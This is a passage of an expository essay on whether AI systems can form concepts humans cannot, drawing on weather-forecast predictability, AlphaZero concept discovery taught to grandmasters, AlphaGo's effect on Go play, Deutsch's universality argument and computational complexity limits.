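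The argument works better for communication than for the senses. An eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, yet people still form abstractions from what they see. They have to, because nobody can act sensibly on 10 million separate facts and the same cup never produces the same image twice.

Prediction can also push a system towards abstraction. GraphDOP's internal state contains about 41 million numbers (40,320 × 1,024), too many to be much of a bottleneck. But its developers randomly hid a quarter of the satellite observations and half of the others during training, which made memorizing particular readings less useful than learning how the atmosphere behaves. Meteorological Technology International reports that AIFS-DOP, which learned from observations alone, predicts winds and pressure patterns that fit together as the Earth's rotation requires. Engineers can also add a bottleneck,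 such as AlphaEarth's 64 numbers.

Lawrence could reasonably object that these are only regularities in the data. Newton's laws apply to planets, bridges and footballs, while AIFS-DOP can't apply what it has learned about wind to anything else. It's unclear whether a machine with a wide range of senses would develop ideas that apply as widely as Newton's without being made to. Genewein and colleagues observe that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, but they don't know whether this is enough to solve the problem. Whether machines have formed new concepts from raw data is a separate question.

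### What better sensing can't buy

No set of sensors is perfect, and small errors about today's weather become large ones later. If errors double every d days, halving the initial error makes a forecast useful for only d days longer. Cutting it to a tenth adds log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is five days if errors double every day and a half. This matches a 2019 study in which Zhang and colleagues used detailed simulations to examine how far ahead anyone could predict weather outside the tropics. They found that cutting initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days.

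In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the doubling time of errors isn't constant, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms. If it were constant, enough precision would allow a forecast of any length.

In a standard model of turbulence, each time the size of the smallest error halves, the extra forecast time gained is about 63% of the previous gain. Suppose the first halving adds five days. The next three add 3.1, 2.0 and 1.2 days, and the infinite series adds up to 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. The first four halvings account for more than 11 of those days, so even infinitely fine sensors would add only about two more. The five days are an assumption, but Lorenz's calculation gave a similar limit of a little over two weeks.

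Work with AI models has challenged this limit. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim looked for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast the best forecasts for each day of 2020. With these conditions, its ten-day forecast errors fell by an average of 86%, and its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

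Vonich and Hakim found the starting conditions by using the weather that followed, so their result doesn't mean that anyone can forecast a month ahead. Some of their adjustments probably made up for flaws in GraphCast rather than errors in the observations. When they used the same starting conditions in Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, after four days.

The AI models may also be unsuited to this test. Selz and Craig (2023) gave Pangu-Weather tiny initial errors and found that they didn't grow as fast as they do in physics-based simulations. A model without that rapid growth would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week figure also comes from models, so it could be wrong. But these experiments give little reason to expect that a mind with direct access to every satellite would know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now.

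It might do better at predicting whether a whole season will be unusually wet. Seasonal averages depend partly on ocean temperatures, which change slowly, so the two-week limit on forecasting daily weather doesn't apply to them.

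## Have machines already formed concepts that people lack?

Computers have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. A program can win just by looking further ahead, so these wins don't show that machines have concepts people lack. Better evidence comes from studies of what a program has learned and whether people can learn it too.

### Why winning is not enough

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. It evaluated them using familiar concepts supplied by its programmers, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. Its speed took it far beyond what an unaided person could do, but it did this without forming any new concepts.

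An expert's surprise is weak evidence that a machine has formed a new concept. Kasparov was astonished by the second game of his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, in which the computer slowly built up an advantage and gave him no counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he accused IBM of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years.

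A program can also play well without searching ahead and still lack general concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a neural network that plays at grandmaster level without explicit search. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, its play drops close to amateur level. A person who understands why an exposed king is in danger can use that knowledge wherever the pieces start. The network seems to depend much more on positions like those it was trained on.

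AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a better place to look for new concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many ordinary human chess concepts in its network. So even a self-taught program reinvents much of what people know about chess, and anyone looking for new concepts has to separate them from the familiar ones.

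### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass to another and that the recipient can then use to solve new problems.

To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers first compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero then searched ahead from each position, which produced one preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones.

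AlphaZero's network represents every position as a list of numbers, with 16,384 in the layer the researchers mainly used. They looked for a second list, the concept vector, that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one sequence to others. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. At every step, the score had to be at least as high in the preferred sequence as in the worse ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero.

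This method assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal space. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss concepts represented in other ways. Networks don't always store things along straight lines, since the language model that counts characters does so along a curve in six dimensions.

The researchers then tested whether the concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something specific to the concept.

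The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. In the main layer, AlphaZero's positions produced 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857, about 5% fewer. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions the researchers used.

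This shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't quite show that people lack the concept. Grandmasters might know an idea and avoid it because they think it is bad or too risky against a human opponent.

Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 concepts remained after filtering. Choosing a student that didn't already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of them, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest. The first figure comes from the requirement that the student start without knowing the concept, so it doesn't estimate how many concepts are impossible to teach.

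### What the grandmasters learned

Grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts, as described in the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues). Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, without being told what the concepts were. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

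| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference in the resulting position was that Black's pawn had moved forward, which weakened the black king's protection. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but solved two of the four new ones.

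Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The combination seems new, as does the judgment that it works in this kind of position. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it weighs considerations. For instance, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. They deliberately count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge". This is reasonable to study, but it is much less than an idea that contains nothing people already know. They also point out that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already have meanings.

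The evidence of learning is encouraging but thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The preprint describes a grandmaster who solved a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn down, studied AlphaZero's analysis and then failed a new puzzle on the same concept.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if eight scores rose, two fell and the total gain was 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real but much less certain than it would be with the published standard error.

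A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They think this is less likely with elite players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. But they could have tested it by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they trained the computer student on random positions for comparison. On the other hand, the scoring may have understated what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

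If the improvement is real, AlphaZero found ideas that some of the world's best players missed unaided and could partly learn from a few examples. These ideas are therefore beyond the unaided limit, at least for those players in those positions, but within the limit of understanding. The preprint goes further and describes AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study can't establish that, because before showing any concepts to the grandmasters, the researchers discarded every one that they couldn't teach to another program. If AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn, this method would probably miss them.

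The players learned from examples because nobody had a good way to put the concepts into words. Press and Golubev (2026) have since tried to do this with language models in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They judge an explanation by whether the idea it describes also applies to new positions. Leading models did poorly when asked directly, and often just described the board. Press and Golubev's method, which looks for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative, nearly tripled the average score. The method could help people learn from chess programs, but it can only find ideas that a language model can describe.

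### How AlphaGo changed human play

Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in 2016, is the most famous example of a machine's originality. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. But one move isn't a concept, and to learn a concept from AlphaGo, people would have to recognize the idea behind its moves and use it in other games.

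In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from earlier games more often, and these new moves got better over time.

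Other research suggests that the programs caused much of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017. Play then improved by two percentage points in less than two years, and young players gained considerably more than older ones. In a natural experiment, Go players who had no access to such programs while serving in the Korean army didn't improve significantly, but their peers outside the army did.

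Some of this improvement may just be memorization. Players can learn a program's opening moves by heart without knowing why they are good, and they will then score higher on a measure based on a program's judgment. Professionals also changed how they weighed two concepts they already had, corner territory and outside influence. They used to think that invading a corner early in the game gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board, but AlphaGo and its successors did it often, and professionals soon copied them.

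Memorization is less useful in the middle of a game, when nearly every position is new. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied whether players now leave more of the board unsettled. They divided each position into groups of stones and contested areas, then used a Go program to see how the expected control of each changed when they added a stone at random. They counted two areas as linked if they tended to change together. From the network of links, they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

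Tension was higher in professional games after 2016 than before, and only slightly lower than in a strong program's games. Players hadn't simply copied where programs put their stones. On measures such as the distance from the previous move, they hadn't become more like the tournament programs in the study. So professionals may have learned to keep more interdependent problems open, even though Halford's participants could relate only a few variables at once. Professionals still handle these positions less well than programs do, and in close games their error rate rises through the late middlegame.

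AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, because tension began to rise after 2008. Programs had improved by then, but they still needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals. Tension rose fastest around AlphaGo's victory, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its level in earlier decades.

Like the chess study, this shows people learning from a machine that had passed the unaided limit, but it can't show how much of the machine's play they failed to learn. After losing to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat that version 89–11. The programs' play clearly reflects a lot about Go that people don't know, but some of it may be many small judgments about particular positions, with no general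 idea behind them.

### Variables from video

Board games come with ready-made pieces and rules, but in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts in video of physical systems without giving their neural network any physics. They trained the network to predict the next frames, estimated how few numbers it needed to describe the system at each moment, and then trained another network to make predictions using only that many.

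One of their systems was a double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another. In physics, four numbers describe its state: two angles and the speeds at which they change. The method's estimate was about 4.7, which the researchers rounded down to four. Two of the network's variables roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers couldn't identify the other two. When they restarted the training, they again got four variables, but not the same ones.

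This doesn't mean the network had discovered unknown physics. If a and b are the two angles, then a + b and a − b contain the same information, and so do countless more complicated mixtures. Training a network only to predict doesn't favor the mixture that people find simplest. Physicists already understand the double pendulum, so the strange variables don't pass any of the three limits.

The method also found eight variables for a lava lamp and about 24 for a flame. These are more interesting because nobody had a comparably short description of those videos. But the researchers' failure to interpret a variable doesn't show that no human could interpret it. The same problem applies to the numbers inside ECMWF's GraphDOP.

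Later work has tried to make such variables easier to use. In 2025 Moore, Mann and Chen published a method of searching for variables in which a complicated system follows simple linear equations. The mathematics of such equations is well developed, so people can analyse the system's behaviour even if the variables are unfamiliar. If a variable keeps appearing when training restarts and also helps to predict a different system, that would be a useful sign that it is a real new concept. Angle, for example, is useful for pendulums, planets and doors.

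### The abstraction barrier

AlphaZero and Chen's network learned without human texts, while today's language models learn mainly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that this training confines them to human concepts, a hypothesis they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. If the hypothesis is correct, these models can recombine human ideas with superhuman speed and memory but can't form basic new ones.

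Lerchner's broader underlying argument, as Genewein and colleagues summarize it, is that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because it only manipulates symbols, and an agent that experiences the world has to connect those symbols to physical reality. The weak point is the word "experiences". A robot with a camera can connect symbols to objects in the sense that it can use the symbols to predict and act. To exclude such a robot, Lerchner needs to show that forming concepts requires conscious experience, which is much more controversial than the claim that it requires contact with the world.

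To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern language model on the usual amount of text, but text that contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is surely right, but a brilliant person locked in a pre-Newtonian library wouldn't have produced general relativity either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's *Principia* in 1687 and general relativity in 1915, and thousands of people contributed, with the help of telescopes and laboratories. So the thought experiment shows how much science depends on observation and accumulated work, but not that machines have a special weakness.

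A fairer test, suggested by Hassabis, is whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he thought it clearly could not. Genewein and colleagues quote him and present this as a test for superintelligence, but by Hassabis's own definitions it would be part of a test for AGI, since a human brain has already done it. Passing would show that a machine could form deep new concepts, but not that it could form any beyond human reach.

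### Models that know only the past

Researchers have begun to build language models that could take this kind of test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several that learned only from old texts, including TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900. One of the largest, Talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Old books have to be scanned, and modern AI systems that read the scans can insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers used conventional text-recognition software. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events. If a model correctly explains an event from after its cut-off date, later knowledge has probably leaked into its training data. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model may fail to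 reproduce facts from that data.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) uses another method to check the 1840 cut-off of a model of classical Chinese. It takes histories written after 1840 and compares the probability that this model and a modern one assign to their accounts of each year. If the cut-off worked, the 1840 model should do worse, relative to the modern one, on events after 1840.

These tests show whether a model knows about events after its cut-off. Researchers need to establish this before they can test whether the model can invent later ideas. There is still no clear case of such a model independently working out a major scientific theory that came after its cut-off.

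A failure would also be hard to interpret for now. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie had. If Talkie couldn't derive general relativity, the reason might be too little training or weak reasoning rather than an abstraction barrier. A better test would start with smaller discoveries and compare Talkie with a modern model of the same size on problems that need no later knowledge. If the two reasoned equally well but Talkie never formed a later concept from the evidence available at the time, the case for a barrier would be stronger.

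### Could practice supply what text doesn't?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful actions, so it doesn't have to imitate people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that systems trained this way can invent new knowledge, because they are rewarded for strategies that work even if no human has ever tried them. AlphaZero is a good example. Today's language models also get a lot of reinforcement learning after learning from text, so "trained on human concepts" describes them less well than it used to.

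Defenders of the barrier can reply that people gave AlphaZero the board, the rules and the aim of the game. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new one. They class Move 37 as exploration, and most AI achievements to date, including new mathematical proofs, as either exploration or new combinations of familiar ideas. AlphaZero therefore shows that a machine can find useful ideas its makers didn't know, but not that it can work out for itself what the pieces and rules should be.

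Science often requires new concepts. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) calls a scientific problem easy if it is clear from the start what the solution should optimize, even if solving it takes a lot of engineering. Predicting the shapes of proteins is easy in this sense. The hard problem is to find the right concepts, as scientists did with relativity, genetics and the periodic table. A reward for better predictions might lead a machine to new concepts, but someone still has to decide what is worth predicting.

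Practice is also slower outside games. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess perfectly. A machine could invent physical theories just as quickly, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it would have to test them at the speed of real experiments. They don't think this would necessarily prevent superintelligence as they define it, because huge groups of human-level AIs might outperform large organizations. Such groups could pass the aided limit through speed and numbers, without having any ideas that people couldn't understand.

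Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* describes a proposal by the researcher Zahavy to let AI systems run experiments in a simulated laboratory and form new hypotheses from the results. This might well produce useful concepts, especially about systems whose basic rules people know but whose behaviour they don't understand. It is less promising for fundamental physics. In a simulation built on Newton's laws, Mercury would follow the orbit those laws predict. The real planet's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than this, about a hundredth of a degree, which general relativity explains. A machine that experimented only in the simulation would never encounter the discrepancy.

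## Could a person with enough time and paper think whatever a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything a machine could think. Any general-purpose computer can do the same computations as any other, and he extends this principle to minds. If he is right, a superintelligence could be faster than people and have a better memory, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand.

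### What a universal computer is

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works along a strip of paper, one square at a time. At each step it reads the symbol in the square, and a fixed list of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule comes next. Turing based the machine on a human clerk doing sums with a pencil. He proved that one such machine, called a universal computer, can imitate any other by reading its description from the strip and doing whatever the other machine would do.

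Simple operations are enough because they can be combined into complicated ones. A machine that can only count and add can still multiply 7 by 8 by adding up eight sevens. A phone can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that even a quantum computer can't compute anything an ordinary computer can't, although the ordinary one may need vastly more time. A person can follow Turing's rules too, so a person with unlimited paper and time is a universal computer.

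Computers become universal at a threshold. Nobody can make a basic pocket calculator play chess, but once a machine can store instructions and choose between them according to earlier results, it can run any program. Further improvements only add speed or storage. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold and that people are already past it.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and has repeated it since. In short, as Deutsch (2019) puts it in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can equalize. The full argument has six steps:

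1. A universal computer can do any computation that any other computer can. (For machines of Turing's type, this is a theorem. That such machines can compute everything that any step-by-step method can is a conjecture, the Church–Turing thesis, and nobody has found a counterexample since the 1930s.)
2. A person with enough paper is a universal computer. (This is an observation, since people can follow the rules.)
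3. All thinking is computation. (This is a conjecture. It rests on the idea that a computer can simulate any physical process, which Genewein and colleagues describe as widely accepted. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, and suggests that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.)
4. People can explain anything that can be explained. (This is a philosophical conjecture, which we can call explanatory universality.)
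5. Other minds can therefore exceed ours only in speed and memory. (This follows if the earlier steps are true.)
6. People can add speed and memory to themselves. (Paper and computers already do some of this, but the rest is a prediction about engineering.)

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of Deutsch's views, includes his answer from the book. He argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

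Rees might reply that an alien brain could have special hardware for concepts we can't form. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch responds that any special part of a brain must communicate with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person could get the missing ability from an implant.

This is a strong reply because it covers any special ability a brain might have, including one for picturing 14 dimensions. But it also changes the question, because Hassabis was comparing machines with the brains people have now. If someone needs an implant to grasp an idea, the brain they were born with couldn't grasp it, however well anyone explained it, so by his standard the idea would still be beyond human.

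Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. On this view, chimpanzees fail to understand quantum theory mainly because they have the wrong program. That makes Rees's comparison harder to dismiss. If a brain can be powerful enough to run a human mind and still not understand quantum theory, computing power doesn't guarantee understanding. Some possible program might be as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. To rule this out, Deutsch needs explanatory universality, which doesn't follow from facts about computers.

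Patel doubted that even humans can all explain the same things. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, because what they lack is knowledge and a culture that values it. Many of his relatives had to migrate, and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Their experience shows how much people can learn when they have to, but since nearly every child learns a language, it is weak evidence that everyone could learn quantum computing.

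### Does the clerk understand?

Suppose an immortal clerk runs a large language model by hand. If the model needs a hundred billion operations for each word, and the clerk does one a second, the first word takes about 3,200 years. Almost all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers. The clerk then looks up the result in a list and writes down a word. The clerk could do all of this perfectly without knowing whether the model was writing a recipe or proving a theorem.

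The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running a program either.

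Many critics of Searle's Chinese room argument replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. If they are right, a person can carry out every step of a machine's thought while the understanding belongs to something else. So the fact that people can execute any program doesn't show that they can understand whatever a machine understands.

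A commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that as a kindergartner he could have learned every basic operation a computer needs, and so could have performed any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a step he couldn't have worked it out again.

Deutsch agrees that following instructions isn't understanding. He reserves "thinking" for creating explanations, and he agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people do this by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. He mentions an old description of the computer as a "Totally Obedient Moron", which has no idea what it is doing or why. The clerk who only follows the rules is behaving like one. Deutsch argues that even copying someone's complicated behaviour takes more than following rules, because the learner has to guess what each action is for.

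A curious clerk running a chess program by hand could come to understand part of it. The clerk might notice that one number always drops when the king is exposed, guess that it measures the king's safety, and test the guess by changing the position. Researchers study neural networks in much the same way. The clerk's understanding would come from explaining what the number does, with the years of arithmetic serving only as evidence.

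This is a good answer to the Chinese room, but the theorem about universal computers then no longer supports the conclusion about understanding. That conclusion depends on whether people can always find the explanation, or at least follow it once someone else has found it. Deutsch told Patel that his belief that all interesting problems are soluble is a "philosophical theory" that no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that opposing claims are bad explanations. People say, for instance, that nobody will ever simulate a brain, but unless they give a reason why it is impossible, they could say the same about anything. Deutsch thinks that anyone who calls a problem incomprehensible should have something comparable to the proof mathematicians have when they call a problem undecidable.

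That is a good reason to be suspicious when someone declares a particular mystery insoluble, but a weaker reason to think that nothing is beyond us. If there were a concept people couldn't form, they probably couldn't explain what it was or why they couldn't form it. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that the human mind may be closed to some truths in this way.

History gives Deutsch some support, since students now learn quantum theory and relativity, which once baffled leading physicists. But this evidence is biased, because any theory that people can't understand would be missing from the textbooks.

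Working memory limits are another reason for doubt. Paper used only as storage wouldn't have helped Halford's participants with five interacting variables. Deutsch could call this limit a shortage of memory, which technology can fix, but the technology might have to enlarge the brain's own working memory, which no existing device can do.

### What "enough time" leaves out

A person working at one step a second, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps in 80 years. A laptop does that many in roughly a second. A computation of 10^20 steps would take one person about 3 × 10^12 years, over 200 times the age of the universe, while a leading supercomputer could finish it in under two minutes. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they would still need about 400 years.

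Deutsch accepts that some computations need more time or memory than anyone could have. He told Patel that some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of places, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve, and that no computer inside the universe could simulate all of it. But he insists that lacking the time or memory to compute something is different from being unable to compute it at all.

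*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, objects that this confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. By the same reasoning, all computers would be equally capable, which they plainly aren't. Deutsch could fairly reply that he explicitly makes an exception for speed and memory, so the question is how much that exception covers.

"Enough time and paper" can mean a great deal of both, according to complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed for a problem grow with its size. Aaronson writes that the differences it studies are so vast that "one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Both are finite reading tasks, but the number of possible books has about a million digits.

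The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while trying every combination of n on-off switches takes 2^n. With n = 100, the multiplication takes 10,000 steps, which a patient person could do in a few hours. Trying every switch combination takes about 10^30 steps, which would take the supercomputer 40,000 years. Because 2^20 is about a million, a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same time, so a better method would help far more than a faster machine on problems like this.

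Aaronson describes a giant table that shows how much an "in principle" argument can ignore. He assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a sensible next reply beside each one. The table would be finite, though far too big to fit in the observable universe, and a computer that looked up its replies there could pass as human. He concludes that if computers can't hold a human conversation, the reason can't be that the task is uncomputable.

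Given unlimited time and memory, a lookup table could match a brilliant physicist in any conversation of a fixed length. So a comparison between minds that ignores time and memory leaves out most of what distinguishes intelligence from looking things up.

Knowledge depends on resources too. In 2011, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A simple program would eventually find the next prime, but nobody would have said that mathematicians already knew it. Aaronson suggests that the difference is efficiency. People have a fast method for writing out the digits of the known prime, but no method that they can prove is fast for finding the next one.

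The same is true of explanations. Deutsch himself describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively, so how quickly a mind finds a good explanation depends heavily on how well it guesses. A machine that guessed much better than people might find a theory in a year that they wouldn't reach in a trillion years, though they might understand it once they saw it. Deutsch could say that people can learn to guess better too, but they might not catch up.

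### Limits that machines share

No amount of speed would let a machine compute everything. Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if it was predicted to stop and stopping if it was predicted to run forever. The predictor would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

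In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a related result about mathematics. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. A superintelligence could add new axioms, as people can, but the theorem would also apply to the larger set.

The philosopher John Lucas and later Penrose argued that people escape this limit because mathematicians can see that their own rules are consistent, while a computer can't see that its rules are. If they were right, people would have an ability that machines lack, the reverse of what Hassabis has in mind. Aaronson finds the argument unconvincing. It requires the computer to reason from rules it knows to be free of error, even though human mathematicians can make mistakes. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, wrongly believed that his own system was consistent.

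Deutsch doesn't think undecidable problems threaten his claim about understanding. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties. They couldn't make some predictions, but they could still understand the law. This seems right, since people understand Turing's proof even though they can't build the predictor it rules out.

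Other problems are solvable but may take too long. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. It could try every string of symbols, but for n = 1,000 that would take at least 2^1,000 attempts. Gödel wrote that if a method needed only about n or n² steps, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

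This is an early version of the most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as large Sudoku puzzles. Aaronson says that if the two were equal, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all experts assume they aren't equal. If they're right, there are puzzles that no program, however intelligent, can solve quickly in every case.

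Genewein and colleagues note that superintelligent systems would face these limits too, but that many of the limits apply only to the worst cases, and approximate solutions are often good. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how, in March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, which is less than a hundredth of a percent. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, though a delivery company could have used the route without that proof.

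Beliefs about which problems are hard can also turn out to be wrong. A standard hard problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed number c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a faster method. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released a version of its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

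The improvement is tiny, because the exponent in the new methods grows in proportion to n log log n/√(log n), only slightly slower than n itself. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible and preserves many of the results that depended on the old one, with slightly smaller exponents. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whereas the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Whether P equals NP is still unknown.

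The episode slightly supports Deutsch's view. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for more than 25 years without finding such a method, but they understood it quickly once they saw it. According to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs, intended to be simple, within two days of the announcements.

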